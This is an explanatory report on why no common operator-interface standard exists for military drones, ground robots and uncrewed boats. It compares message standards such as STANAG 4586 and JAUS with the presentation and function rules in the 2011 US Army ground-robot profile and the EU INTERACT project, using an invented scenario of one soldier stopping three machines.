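# Human-machine interface standards for military autonomous systems and why none has been agreed

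## Operators, interfaces and what a standard could fix

A military autonomous system is a drone, ground robot, boat or similar machine that carries out some tasks by itself after a person, the operator, has started it. The operator monitors and directs the machine through an interface, which includes displays, sounds, buttons, speech and the software behind them. The operator works from a control station, which may be a handheld unit or a room full of consoles. Armed forces buy these machines from many makers, most of which supply their own screens and controls. Several standards cover the data that pass between control station and vehicle, but no standard that armed forces generally follow specifies what the operator sees, hears and does.

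Without a common controller, soldiers first notice the extra weight they have to carry. *Soldiers Train With* (Montanaro, 2025), a US Army account of a trial in Germany, reports that many of the army's short-range reconnaissance drones come with a controller that works only with that drone, so a unit with several kinds of drone carries several controllers. An army official complained to the news site DefenseScoop about the prospect of "five different controllers with five different batteries", each requiring its own training. Operators also have more to remember, though this problem is less visible.

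### One soldier, three machines

Suppose one soldier orders a quadcopter drone, a tracked ground robot and a crewless boat, each from a different maker, to search a stretch of river and its banks. Ten minutes later some children come down to the water, and the soldier has to stop all three machines. In Afghanistan, village children were the first people to confront a ground robot that US troops sent out, according to *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a National Research Council workshop summary.

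The soldier has to send each machine its task (search between the bridge and the weir), the limits on that task (stay below fifty metres, keep off the road), permission for anything the machine may not do without approval, and the order to stop. Each machine has to send back its position and state, what it will do next, how uncertain its findings and forecasts are, any faults, and any requests, such as a call for help when it meets a ditch.

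Engineers have written much of this down, though in scattered places. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from fourteen sources, including rules from NASA, the US aviation regulator and the international standards body ISO. Thirty-five are about showing the machine's status. NASA's version covers projected as well as current status, such as battery charge compared with the distance left to travel, and includes an assessment of how uncertain the projection is. Ten are about giving notice when the machine changes how it operates, fourteen about letting the operator configure it, and eleven about overriding it or shutting it down. Four deal with starting up, including the rule that a person must authorize a restart after an emergency stop. Only three require a decision aid to tell the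 operator when it can't handle a problem. The number of requirements on a subject doesn't measure its importance. None of the fourteen sources is a military standard, so needs that arise only under fire or jamming may be missing.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, offers a shorter scheme. The operator should be able to monitor the machine's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). A stop button provides directability, but much of the trouble with stop orders concerns predictability, because the soldier may not know what the boat will do after the button is pressed.

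### Steering, supervising and losing track

Under hand control, the soldier watches the video, moves a stick, sees the machine respond and corrects its movement. This loop breaks when the soldier's eyes or hands are busy elsewhere. Supervisory control moves the loop into the machine. As the engineer Thomas Sheridan defines it, the operator programs a computer intermittently and receives information from it continually, while the computer steers using its own sensors and motors. *Recommended Considerations for Human-Robot Interaction Communication Requirements* (Lackey, Barber and Martinez, 2014) applies this definition to soldiers on foot. Nobody can steer three machines by hand at once, so the river search has to run under supervisory control, though the soldier may still switch back to hand control to get the robot out of its ditch.

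The two styles need different interfaces. At the 2004 workshop, Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University described ways of directing small fixed-wing drones. Operators' median performance time was 1.44 seconds with a joystick, 1.61 seconds with a handheld physical model of the aircraft, and 2.62 seconds with graphics on a pocket computer. The joystick had to be held constantly, while the slower graphic interface kept the last commanded heading and height until the operator changed them, so the operator could look away. A standard based on speed alone would have favored the joystick, which would have been worse for the soldier at the river.

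Puscas reports that people cannot keep a steady watch over a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The engineer Mica Endsley has argued that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know what is happening and be able to take over.

The overseer loses situation awareness, which Endsley's standard account divides into three levels. The soldier perceives that the drone is over the east bank and the boat is in midstream, comprehends that nothing is watching the west bank, and projects that the drone will run short of power before it can cross. An interface can support perception well but comprehension and projection badly. Three accurate maps on three screens would do this, because none of them shows the gap on the west bank.

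Workload is the demand that operating a system places on a person's attention, memory and hands, relative to that person's capacity. David Dahn, who designed control units for the US Army, told the workshop that switching between systems and working in different modes can easily overload operators. In the Afghan trials, one robot occupied at least two infantry soldiers, one to control it and another to watch their surroundings. Newer interfaces do better in easier conditions. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. They maintained awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they shifted towards reacting to exceptions. The pilots used one interface for all the drones and did not face the dangers of combat.

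The last of these human problems, mode confusion, bears most directly on standards. A mode, as *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines it, is an operational state with its own behaviours, goals and priorities; a phone's airplane mode is a familiar case. Mode confusion arises when the operator's mental model of the machine differs from the machine's actual state. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists design flaws that can cause it:

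- the user misreads the interface;
- the machine changes mode without a command;
- the machine behaves alike in every mode except one or a few;
- the machine gives no proper sign that its mode has changed.

If the drone's battery runs low during the search, the drone switches itself from searching to flying home. If only a small icon shows the change, the soldier may still believe the drone is covering the east bank. The soldier may also press the button that pauses a search and find that it has no effect on a flight home.

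### Four kinds of standard and one stop order

People who ask for "a standard interface" may want any of four kinds of rule. The table gives an invented example of each, applied to the stop order.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | A specimen rule for stopping | What makers may still do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message standard | The format and meaning of data between control station and vehicle | The stop message carries this number and these fields | Place, colour and handling of the button |
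| Function standard | What every operator must be able to see and do | The operator can stop one vehicle or all, and can see which have stopped | One button, a spoken word or a menu |
| Presentation standard | The look, sound, placement and handling of information and controls | A red button at the top right, with a tone on confirmation | What the vehicle does after the press |
| Performance requirement | What a trained operator must understand or achieve, whatever the design | Nine soldiers in ten halt all three machines within five seconds and can state what each is now doing | The whole design |

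JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, is a family of message standards from the engineering society SAE International. OpenJAUS's *Management* lists messages to set an emergency, clear it, resume and reset. In the documentation of Active-IST, a software library for JAUS, the emergency message carries code 1 for "Stop", and the component that receives it goes into an emergency state. The vehicle can then report one of a fixed set of conditions, which OpenJAUS's *ReportStatus* (2019) gives as initializing, ready, standby, shutdown, failure, emergency or unknown. If both use these messages, one maker's control station can send a stop to another maker's robot and read the reply.

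"Emergency" describes the software, though, and the quadcopter is still forty metres up, so something has to happen to the aircraft too. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has several automatic responses to faults, and a stop button could reasonably trigger any of them. The milder ones in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* are to hold (a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles), to return and to land. "Disarm" stops the motors at once. "Flight termination" turns off the controllers and moves the outputs to preset values, which may release a parachute.

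Two drones of the same model can respond differently to the same switch. In Cleanflight, open-source software for small drones, one setting determines whether the kill switch cuts the motors instantly or triggers the drone's response to losing its radio link. Another setting determines whether that response is a controlled landing or a drop. One soldier's drone could therefore land while another's crashes, depending on how someone else configured them weeks before.

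A boat that cuts its engine drifts downstream, so it has to keep the engine running to stay in place. On land, halting and cutting the power are more alike, but they still differ. Doosan Robotics' *Robot state transition*, the manual for an industrial robot arm, distinguishes a state that cuts power to the motors and brakes from a controlled stop. "Stop" can therefore mean at least three things: stay in place, come to rest somewhere safe, or shut down. The difference between staying in place and shutting down matters most when children are underneath the drone, because a drone that shuts down could fall on them.

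A message standard could close this gap by giving each meaning its own code, and a function standard could close it by requiring three separate commands. A presentation standard alone cannot, and it might even do harm, because a soldier who sees three identical red buttons may expect them to do the same thing. Lackey and colleagues include predictability among the design rules they adapt for robots, with the example of a system that always stops when commanded, but nobody can test a machine against that rule until "stop" has been defined.

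Presentation still matters once the meaning is settled, and rules for it can be quite exact. One US federal regulation in the collection by Mavridou and colleagues requires warnings to use at least two of hearing, sight and touch. An expert Puscas interviewed said colour and font size are important but "not the place to start", and the stop order supports that view.

Performance requirements avoid the dispute over buttons by measuring how well operators perform, but they are hard to make precise enough for anyone to fail. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, asked for interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators", which leaves the tester to decide what counts as understandable. More precise tests are possible. Slides from 2025 presented by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe soldiers ranking up to seven controllers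 for driving and five for gunnery, while researchers also timed how long it took to defeat targets. One controller outperformed another, so the choice of controller can make a measurable difference. However, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the power to intervene means little unless the operator also has time to comprehend the incoming information. A test would therefore also need to check whether a soldier who halts three machines in two seconds can say where they are.

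A common controller is a separate matter. It is one control station or program that directs several types of uncrewed vehicle. The German trial tested one, built on the US Army's Nett Warrior system, and soldiers called its software "simpler" and more "user-friendly" than what they were used to. The programme's own public affairs office reported this praise and gave no measurements. Montanaro also mentions in passing that the drones' makers had to update their firmware before the system would work, which is more telling. An army can get a common controller without any general standard, by persuading makers to adapt to it one at a time. Nor does a standard require a common controller, just as car makers all put the brake to the left of the accelerator but sell different dashboards. A common controller can also fail the stop test completely, if the same button makes the drone hover, the robot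 brake and the boat drift.

### Degrees of agreement

"Agreed", like "standard", can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a body has published a text that makers may follow or not, such as SAE International's *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, which covers the core JAUS messages and was reaffirmed in April 2015. Ratification goes further because governments formally accept the text, as NATO members have done with STANAG 4586, the alliance's standard for messages between control stations and uncrewed aircraft. A ministry can then make a standard compulsory by writing it into a directive or a contract. Use is separate from all of these, and it is the only one soldiers notice. It can even come before formal agreement. The team behind the controller tried in Afghanistan chose a joystick whose shape and buttons the soldiers already knew, although no treaty required it.

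Whether an interface standard has been agreed depends on the kind of standard. Message standards have been published and ratified, and only their use is in doubt. For performance, the United States has a compulsory but vague requirement. Many lists of functions have been published, but Mavridou and colleagues had to draw on fourteen sources to assemble theirs, which is some evidence that no single list is authoritative. The claim that no standard has been agreed comes closest to being plainly true for presentation, despite an attempt in a 2011 US profile for controlling ground robots. "Today, everything has its own controller," Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who directed the US Army's office for rapid development, told Breaking Defense. According to a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, *Tomahawk Robotics — Soldier Robotic Controller (SRoC)*, the robot controllers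 in the current inventory cannot control more than one type of system.

### The 2004 workshop

These concerns were already under discussion in November 2004, when the US National Research Council, with support from the Army Research Laboratory, brought together engineers who designed control units and specialists in human performance. Endsley and Sheridan sat on the closing panel. The stated goals for future control units would also have suited the soldier at the river. The units should fit into the soldier's other tasks, monitor and control several systems, and be interchangeable among non-expert soldiers with minimal practice.

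The participants split over whether interfaces should have a "common look and feel". Those in favour wanted shared elements that designers could adjust to each task. The National Research Council summary supports them on at least one point, warning that "chaos results" when individuals make up their own displays and command structures. Those opposed worried about operators' memory. If two machines look the same on screen, the operator may never form a separate mental model of each, and may treat a boat as though it were a drone. As a compromise, the summary suggests allowing common elements but requiring a clear signal of the difference between machines. Both sides argued from experience and general principles, and the summary reports no experiment that compared common with separate interfaces.

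The Afghan trial helps show when each side is right. John Pye's team tested sixty controllers there for a month and chose not to standardize the control interface across air and ground robots. Each operator had one particular robot and operators rarely shared tasks, so a common interface would have helped very little. The soldiers complained about other things, above all the weight, which at six pounds was already too much. A common interface would matter more if one soldier controlled three robots, because that soldier would carry habits from one machine to the next within seconds.

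Armed forces have since moved steadily towards that second situation, but controllers have lagged behind. In C4ISRNET's *the army is pushing for more interoperability between its robots* (2017), a supplier to the Marines said that "every robot comes with its own controller" and that his company had been working on a universal one for several years. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* reports that the US Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command were all still looking for common controllers in October 2026. A month later, the Department of War announced progress on an orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed group of vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

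## Standards for the messages between control station and vehicle

A control station can direct another maker's vehicle only if both use the same messages or some software translates between them. STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for uncrewed aircraft, provides for both. The alliance ratified it in 2002, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. In the third edition, which sets out the whole design in one document, NATO says the standard was meant to address "stovepipe" systems, in which each nation's aircraft has its own radio link, message formats and control station. The fourth and current edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017), leaves the detail to a companion publication, AEP-84, which keeps the third edition's three interface chapters (NATO 2017), though message numbers and wording may differ.

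### How STANAG 4586 divides the work

The core control system is the part of the control station that stays the same whatever the aircraft. It handles mission planning and the monitoring and control of the aircraft, its payload (cameras, radar, weapons) and the radio links. A vehicle-specific module translates between the standard messages and the private format of one type of aircraft. The aircraft's maker generally supplies this module, which can run on the ground, on board, or partly in each place. An aircraft that uses the standard messages directly does not need one.

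Three interfaces surround the core:

- The data link interface carries commands, status reports and warnings between the core and the vehicle-specific module.
- The command and control interface connects the core to headquarters systems, which send taskings and receive reports and images.
- The human-computer interface connects the core to the operator.

The standard is written for supervisory control. The fast control loops that keep an aircraft stable run in the vehicle-specific module. The core runs without guaranteed timing, and the data link interface sets no maximum delay for exchanges between the two. Where an operator has to steer manually in real time, NATO expects the controls to connect directly to the module. The manufacturer's own stick and software then bypass the common messages, so a soldier who switches to manual control may also switch to a different interface.

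The maker can also put its own displays on the operator's screen. No common message set can cover the peculiarities of every aircraft, so the third edition requires the core to accept "remote displays", which are windows that the vehicle-specific module fills with its own content, much as a website fills a browser. The required web format is HTML 4.01, from 1999. In NATO's example, a standard warning light flashes for engine two, the operator clicks on it, and the module sends back a window about that engine. The core controls where the window appears but cannot alter or interpret its contents. This is a sensible way to add new aircraft without rewriting the control station, but it means that two aircraft on one compliant station can show engine trouble in completely different ways.

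### The five levels of interoperability

STANAG 4586 grades how much one nation's control station can do with another's aircraft:

1. It receives images and other sensor data indirectly, through some other system.
2. It receives sensor data directly from the aircraft.
3. It controls and monitors the payload.
4. It controls and monitors the aircraft, except for launch and recovery.
5. It controls and monitors launch and recovery.

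If another unit owns the quadcopter and has granted the soldier at the river only level 3, the soldier can turn its camera towards the children but cannot stop the aircraft, because the core may issue only the messages that the granted level allows. To stop it, the soldier's station would first have to request level 4. If the other station still has control, the module rejects the request unless it is an override.

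An aircraft's level also does not guarantee that all its messages and data formats are standard. Two aircraft can both offer level 2 and send their images in different formats. The third edition defines no standard messages specific to level 5, because launch and recovery differ so much between aircraft. A few basic flight modes, such as launch and automatic landing, have common codes, but the manufacturer's module has to provide the rest.

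### What the operator must be able to see and do

Even the chapter on the human-computer interface does not specify a standard screen. Its requirements fill three pages, while the data link messages take up more than 130. The table lists all of the chapter's requirements in condensed wording.

| Subject | What the control station must give the operator | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A way to enter a time and synchronize it with the aircraft system and headquarters | 1–5 |
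| Messages | The ability to create, receive, display, edit and send every message type that applies | 1–5 |
| Units | One change of units for the whole station, for example from imperial to metric | 1–5 |
| Mission plans | Ways to import, view, save, update and upload plans, and to create and edit them if the station has that capability | 3–5 |
| Aircraft | Controls and displays for every flight mode the aircraft supports, and a way to hand the aircraft to another station and follow the handover | 4–5 |
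| Images | A display for image files from headquarters (levels 1–3) and for moving images if the payload produces them (levels 2–3) | 1–3 |
| Payload | "Sufficient" controls (level 3) and displays (levels 2–3), and a way to hand over the payload (level 3) | 2–3 |
| Weapons and other stores | A clearly labelled release control and a lock against accidental release (level 3), and a count of remaining uses (levels 2–3) | 2–3 |
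| Alerts | The ability to display and manage warnings, cautions and advisories | 2–5 |
| Communications | Control of links to headquarters, air traffic control and the data terminals (levels 1–5), and a display of antenna and link status (levels 2–5) | 1–5 |

The designer decides everything else. The chapter sets no requirements for human factors or ergonomics and does not restrict the size, form or components of the interface. It does not specify the number of displays, switches or manual controls, or the format for the data. A pair of workstations in a shelter and a handheld computer both qualify. Elsewhere, the third edition states that compliant control stations need not have identical displays.

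This is a thin function standard. It firmly requires a lock against accidental release, which a tester could check. The requirement to display every applicable message also covers much that the chapter never lists, such as the next waypoint and the minimum energy the aircraft needs to get home. But a designer could meet that requirement with a page of raw numbers. The chapter does not require that the operator be able to tell at a glance which aircraft has changed mode, or find out beforehand what an aircraft will do if its link fails.

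STANAG 4586 does not require anyone to check whether operators understand what they see. Several requirements concern what a "qualified operator" can do, and the armed force that uses the system decides who is qualified. NATO says the developer neither can nor needs to verify this in testing. It acknowledges that nations also need a standard for operators' proficiency, but places that outside the scope of STANAG 4586.

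Other parts of the document contain traces of a presentation standard. The introduction to the status messages mentions "conventional colour codes", with green for nominal, yellow for caution, red for warning and black for failed. The list of reference documents includes several parts of ISO 9241, the international standard on the ergonomics of screens, covering colours, menus and dialogue. The interface chapter refers to none of them. Instead, it refers designers to a separate implementation guide, which is advisory. That guide draws partly on a prototype control station that Canada's defence ministry funded. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, the prototype concentrated on the data link interface.

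### One order to hold position

Suppose the soldier now has level 4 control of the quadcopter and wants it to hold position. The message numbers are from the third edition.

STANAG 4586 requires controls for every supported flight mode, so the soldier must have some way to order a hold. The control could be a button, a menu entry or a shape drawn on a map, with any label. The label matters because the standard has separate codes for holding position ("loiter"), landing automatically, stopping an engine and terminating the flight, and a single "stop" button could mean any of these. Flight termination takes two messages, one to arm it and one to carry it out. The messages for aircraft therefore make the distinctions that a safe stop order needs, but the interface chapter does not prevent a designer from attaching any of these commands to a red button marked "Stop".

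Once the soldier presses the button, the core builds the order from several messages. Message 2001 selects the loiter mode. Message 2004 sets the pattern (a circle, racetrack, figure of eight or hover), altitude and speed. Message 2002 can supply the latitude and longitude. Message 2003 determines whether the aircraft follows preset values or the operator's manual ones. The first technical gap is that the standard does not define where the aircraft loiters if the soldier's station selects preset values for the course, so the maker's module has to choose the location. One maker might use the aircraft's present position and another a point in the mission plan.

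The mode message may leave the core up to one second after the press, and the loiter pattern up to two seconds after. A drone flying at ten metres a second could travel ten metres before the mode message leaves. The interface sets no limit on the delay after a message has left the core.

The module then translates the order. It must already have reported to the core which parts of the loiter message its aircraft can carry out, so a well-designed station would not offer a hover option for a fixed-wing aircraft. The manufacturer decides how the aircraft enters the hold, including whether it brakes hard or overshoots and comes back.

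The core can receive several kinds of reply. If it has asked for an acknowledgement, message 17000 confirms that the order arrived. This message repeats the type and time of the original message but has no field to indicate whether the aircraft will comply. Message 3001 reports the flight mode, and message 3004 reports the loiter pattern in use. Only the position and motion data streamed in message 4000 show that the quadcopter has stopped moving over the ground.

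The standard has no rule for what the soldier sees at this point. The button could turn green when the order leaves the station, when the acknowledgement arrives, when the mode report changes, or when the aircraft is stationary. All four designs use correct messages, but a soldier used to the last would, on the first, think the aircraft had stopped when the order had only been sent. The loiter message also has no field for how long the hold should last. If the link then fails, the aircraft follows its lost-link behaviour, which the third edition classes as specific to each vehicle.

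### Ground robots and the inside of the control station

The tracked robot at the river would need a different set of messages. JAUS, the SAE International message family, began as a US military project for ground robots and now covers uncrewed systems in general. It treats a robot and its control station as collections of software components that offer one another services. JAUS formally defines each service's messages and the protocol for exchanging them, so a maker can implement only the services a robot needs.

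Within the JAUS family, SAE International's *AS6040A JAUS HMI Service Set* (2020) defines messages about the operator's equipment. It covers "human machine interface" capabilities through five services: drawing, pointing device, keyboard, digital control and analog control. These let one program send another a key press or the position of a stick, or ask it to draw something. By the document's own description, compliance means following the message set and protocol, so a robot on which a key means "halt" and one on which it means "reverse" could both comply. The document is therefore not the missing interface standard that its title suggests. STANAG 4586 likewise has messages for drawing lines, arrows and text on a display, but no common rule for what the display should show an operator.

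SAE International marked the service set "stabilized" in December 2020, which means the document remains available but SAE no longer reviews it regularly. A committee usually stabilizes a document when it expects little further change.

The UAS Control Segment architecture deals with the inside of the control station. The US Department of Defense started it, and SAE International has since taken over its publication. It divides the station's software into services with agreed data, so that an armed force can in principle buy the mission planner from one company and the video tool from another. (Its abbreviation, UCS, is confusingly also NATO's abbreviation for a whole control system.)

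The three standards could therefore fit together without much overlap. The US architecture would organize the software within the station, STANAG 4586 would connect the station to aircraft, and JAUS would connect it to ground robots. Kutta Technologies' *Unified Ground Control Station* combines the first two. The company built its program on the open control segment architecture, uses STANAG 4586 for the vehicle link, and reports having flown aircraft ranging from small quadcopters to an uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter. Kutta designed its own screen, with features that it credits to operators and human-factors experts. Another company could build on the same two standards and produce a screen that Kutta's operators would have to learn from scratch.

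### Who has to use them

Nations that ratify STANAG 4586 agree to implement it "in whole or in part", and they can register reservations. A nation has implemented the standard once it issues instructions that all such equipment for its forces must follow it. Until then, manufacturers have no obligation to comply. A contract that asks for compliance must still name the level, the payload and the image format to establish what the station will be able to do.

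The third edition shows how widely NATO hoped the standard would be used. It assigns identification numbers to 67 types of aircraft, from the hand-launched Raven to the Global Hawk. Its table of control stations lists only two, the US Army's One System and the US Navy's TCS. An identification number does not prove that an aircraft complies, and many small drones do not use the standard. Those that run the PX4 autopilot normally use MAVLink, a compact open format from civilian drone projects. JAUS is more firmly established in one area, as the US Army based its 2011 profile for ground robots on it.

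Two dealers' catalogues disagree on the status of the first volume of AEP-84, the 546-page text in which NATO (2017) defines the interfaces. One lists the volume as active. The other marks it as withdrawn, but on a date three days before the publication date it gives, which looks like a clerical error. The second catalogue also records that AEP-97A replaced the second volume of NATO (2017) in 2021.

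None of these standards gives the soldier one set of messages for air, land and water. NATO's STANAG 4817, a standard for control stations that direct vehicles in several domains, is meant to do so. Work on it had begun by May 2019, when Shephard Media's *Military version of Kongsberg's IRIS UxS announced* (2019) reported that the mapping subsidiary of Norway's Kongsberg had based a product on its part in the effort. Janes quotes Brett Steadman, who works on the standard for NATO, as promising a common reference architecture and standard interfaces "at multiple C2 layers", meaning several levels of command and control. Janes writes that the standard "may prove the final piece of the puzzle" for running uncrewed maritime vehicles at scale. That hope concerns connecting systems, and the benefits Steadman names, agility and interchangeability, do not measure how well an operator understands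 those systems.

The US Air Force is standardizing a different boundary, the one between the software that makes tactical decisions and the aircraft that carries them out. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture separates the two so that the service can put one company's autonomy software on another company's airframe. The Air Force applies the architecture in its programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Swapping software this way could make the operator's job harder, because if an aircraft can receive a new supplier's software between missions, its behaviour may change while its shape, name and place on the screen stay the same.

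### How much shared messages solve

Message standards reduce the number of software translators that engineers must write. An armed force with four kinds of control station and ten kinds of aircraft would need forty translators if every pair needed its own, but only fourteen if each kind of station and aircraft had one connection to a common format. A common format also lets a force replace a station without replacing its aircraft, and lets one nation hand control of an aircraft to another in flight.

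The saving is smaller when the translation happens on the ground. NATO warns that engineers may have to integrate and validate a new aircraft's module in every existing control station. Ten aircraft and four stations could still mean forty rounds of validation, though each should take less work than writing a translator from scratch. Only aircraft that use the standard messages and a compatible radio link from the start provide the full saving.

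There is some evidence that a control system can work with vehicles from different makers. SeeByte's *Multi-Domain Integration* describes events at which a single control system assigned tasks to air, surface, underwater and land vehicles from different vendors and nations. SeeByte sells such software, and success here means that the vehicles accepted their tasks. According to the paper, navies want this because each type of vehicle has needed its own operator. Common messages remove the technical reason for that arrangement, but one person may still be unable to do the work of several.

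Message standards connect the control station to the vehicle, but they do not solve the operator's part of the interface problem. NATO itself writes that compliance with STANAG 4586 alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", and names operators' proficiency and the rules for joint operations among the things still missing. At the river, shared messages would let one station reach the quadcopter, and the robot and boat as well if the station also used their formats. The soldier would still need to know which change on the screen means that each machine has obeyed.

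## Attempts to standardize screens, controls and controllers

Armed forces have tried two ways of making interfaces familiar. Some offices have written rules for screens and controls that any manufacturer can follow. Others have chosen a common controller and asked manufacturers to make their vehicles work with it.

### General rules for equipment and maps

MIL-STD-1472 is the US military's general standard for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The 1999 edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering*, has rules for ladders, seats, knobs, labels, warning sounds and helmet displays. Ground-robot designers still cited this edition in 2011. It has about 46 pages on physical controls and about 25 on software, including data entry, feedback, error protection and response times.

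The department deliberately limited its rules for software. In the foreword it explains that beyond basic criteria "the need for flexibility outweighs benefits" that further rules might bring. It corrected errors in the software part, left the rest unchanged, and referred designers to handbooks and style guides. It also promised to consider a national standard as a replacement if one appeared. The foreword cites no experiment as evidence for this preference for flexibility, but the reasoning is sound for menus and layouts, which designers may still improve. It is less convincing for the meaning of commands such as "stop".

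MIL-STD-2525 covers much less and is more exact. It defines the symbols that US forces use on military maps and gives each one a code so that computers can exchange them. Two control stations that follow it will mark a waypoint, a point on a vehicle's planned route, the same way. It is a true presentation standard, but mainly for maps. At the river, it could help the soldier recognize the drone, the robot and the boat on one map, but the soldier would still have to learn a different way to stop each one.

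### The 2011 profile for ground robots

The *UGV Control Interoperability Profile (IOP), Version 0* (2011) is the closest attempt at a standard for how controls are presented. It came from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, a US Army-led office that bought ground robots. It covers "look and feel", screen layouts, movement between screens, alerts and the controller's hardware. Companion profiles set out the JAUS messages that the controller and the robot exchange.

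Much of the document consists of function tables. Each row covers one function, which is something an operator may need to do or see, such as choosing a gear. The row lists the function's reference number, whether it is a control (which changes something) or a status (which informs the operator), and an access level, which determines how quickly the operator can reach it. The row may also include an icon or a "widget", such as a dial.

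| Access level | Where the operator finds the function | Examples from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A physical button, switch, light or joystick | Steering, switching off the screen's light |
| Covered hardware | A physical switch under a protective cover | Sending an emergency stop |
| Always on screen | An area that stays in the same place on every page | The robot's location, a sign that an emergency stop is active |
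| One step in | One or two presses away | An ordinary stop, pausing autonomous driving, battery charge |
| Deeper | Three or more presses away | Adding waypoints, checking the health of a sensor |

The office recommends physical controls for functions that are critical, frequently used, or part of a critical or frequent task, and deeper pages for rarely used functions. This approach works well for standardizing screens of different sizes, because a rule can limit how many presses it takes to reach a button even when the button can't be in the same spot on a phone-sized unit and a vehicle's console.

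The emergency stop is the best example of the method. The operator lifts a cover and presses a switch, so a knock against a door frame is less likely to halt the robot. An icon then stays on every page of the display until the operator cancels the stop. The tables list separate commands for an ordinary "mobility stop", such as a rolling halt, and for pausing autonomous driving. This is already more helpful to the soldier at the river than the interface chapter of STANAG 4586, which does not make these distinctions.

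After an ordinary stop command, the soldier gets a sign that the robot has received it but must check the speed display to learn whether the robot has obeyed. If children are in the robot's path, the cover adds an extra movement before the soldier can make an emergency stop. The emergency-stop table sets no time limit for completing the action, so a tester could not use it to judge whether a particular cover was too awkward.

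The profile gives less protection against mode confusion. It keeps the robot's location on screen at all times, but the operator must take one step to see the current hand-control mode or the state of the plan (stopped, executing, paused or failed). A designer could follow the tables exactly and still build an interface in which an operator looking at another page may not see that the robot has paused its search.

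An alert could make up for that. The office sorts alerts into red warnings, yellow cautions and blue advisories, and adds a tone to warnings. Red and yellow have the same meanings as in STANAG 4586's status messages, a rare case of agreement on presentation. The operator can hide a caution, but has to acknowledge a warning or open its details. The recommended list of alerts includes "Plan Paused" and "Operator Intervention Required" but assigns neither a category. The profile lets the designer choose a category where the list gives none, so one maker's robot could signal "Operator Intervention Required" with a red pop-up and a tone, and another's with a blue notice.

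The profile's spreadsheets for hand controls rank the functions and recommend a label, a type of switch and a side of the grip for each. For some functions they add a second action, such as squeezing the grips while pressing the button for the laser range finder. Few other documents on military robots describe the placement of hand controls in this much detail.

The profile does not bind makers to a particular screen. The office presents the tables as guidance, tells designers to pick only the functions their robot needs, and allows "novel and innovative control techniques". It does require every compliant controller to be able to communicate with robots through the JAUS-based message set. A compliant controller could therefore still work in ways its operators do not expect.

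The presentation part of Version 0 was a good plan, but it too was unfinished. The attached symbol library lists the icons and widgets that a common interface might need but does not contain the drawings, which the office left to a future version. The office also postponed fuller standards for emergency stops, mode selection, basic status and alerts. For choosing a robot, logging in to it and controlling its payload, it had no existing standard to cite and wrote "None at this time". One row assigns the screen's contrast setting to a third software level that the profile never defines.

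Six years later, suppliers were praising the profile for helping software work together. Mads Schmidt of the robot maker QinetiQ told C4ISRNET in 2017 that the Army had worked for a decade on controlling several robots from one controller, and had managed it only recently, thanks to the profile. He reported "a lot of industry buy-in", and an engineer at Harris said his company was making all its robotic systems compatible. Neither man described a screen that operators would recognize from one maker to the next.

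### A guide, a European project and a civilian draft

In 2012 the Pentagon issued a guide to developing and standardizing the interfaces of drone control stations. It followed the 1999 policy of using guides to supply the detail that MIL-STD-1472 left out. Programme offices can choose whether to follow a guide for each aircraft, so publishing one could not by itself standardize the stations.

The European Union's INTERACT research project began in 2021 with 19 participants from 11 countries, according to the European Defence Agency's *INTERoperability Standards for Unmanned Armed ForCes SysTems (INTERACT)* (2021). CDE Almería's *New R&D project to focus on interoperability standards for unmanned systems* puts the budget at 1.5 million euros and describes the aim as a basis for a future standard. The project would therefore not oblige anyone to change a screen. When it ended, the European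 Defence Agency (2023) described the problem as every manufacturer having used its own standards.

INTERACT produced a useful list of functions. In *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems*, Müller, Segor and colleagues say a control station should show each vehicle's position, speed, remaining power, health and autonomy mode. It should also show who owns the vehicle and who is controlling it, which matters when one unit borrows another's drone. For area searches, it should show the estimated coverage. This could show the soldier that nothing is watching the west bank, but STANAG 4586's interface chapter does not specify it.

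The team also proposed a common design for user interfaces. Fraunhofer IOSB, the German institute that led the project, says on its *INTERACT* page that it expects standard interfaces to make handling more consistent across systems, which would help with training and certification. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not measurements of operators using the design.

The project had intended to use STANAG 4817, NATO's planned multi-domain standard, as one of its foundations. Müller and colleagues report that development of the standard stopped during the project, although the introduction to the same paper still calls it "under development". They did not analyse it further. For payload control they used STANAG 4586 instead and proposed extending its aircraft messages to other sensors, such as sonar and lidar. They chose STANAG 4586 because European forces already widely accept it.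 They also considered JAUS but judged it too concerned with ground vehicles.

The project's demonstration was a tabletop exercise. Defence Industry Europe describes a small simulation in which live players handed uncrewed systems from one control station to another, including an ally's. The exercise helped the team find missing standards, and the team planned to set these out in a roadmap. Such an exercise can expose a gap in a procedure, but it is a poor test of whether a tired operator can read the screen.

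Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a project on an interface for the German armed forces, later reviewed INTERACT, STANAG 4817, commercial control systems and open-source software in search of finished products. It found powerful individual products but hardly any interfaces for several vehicles across domains that clearly standardize what the operator uses.

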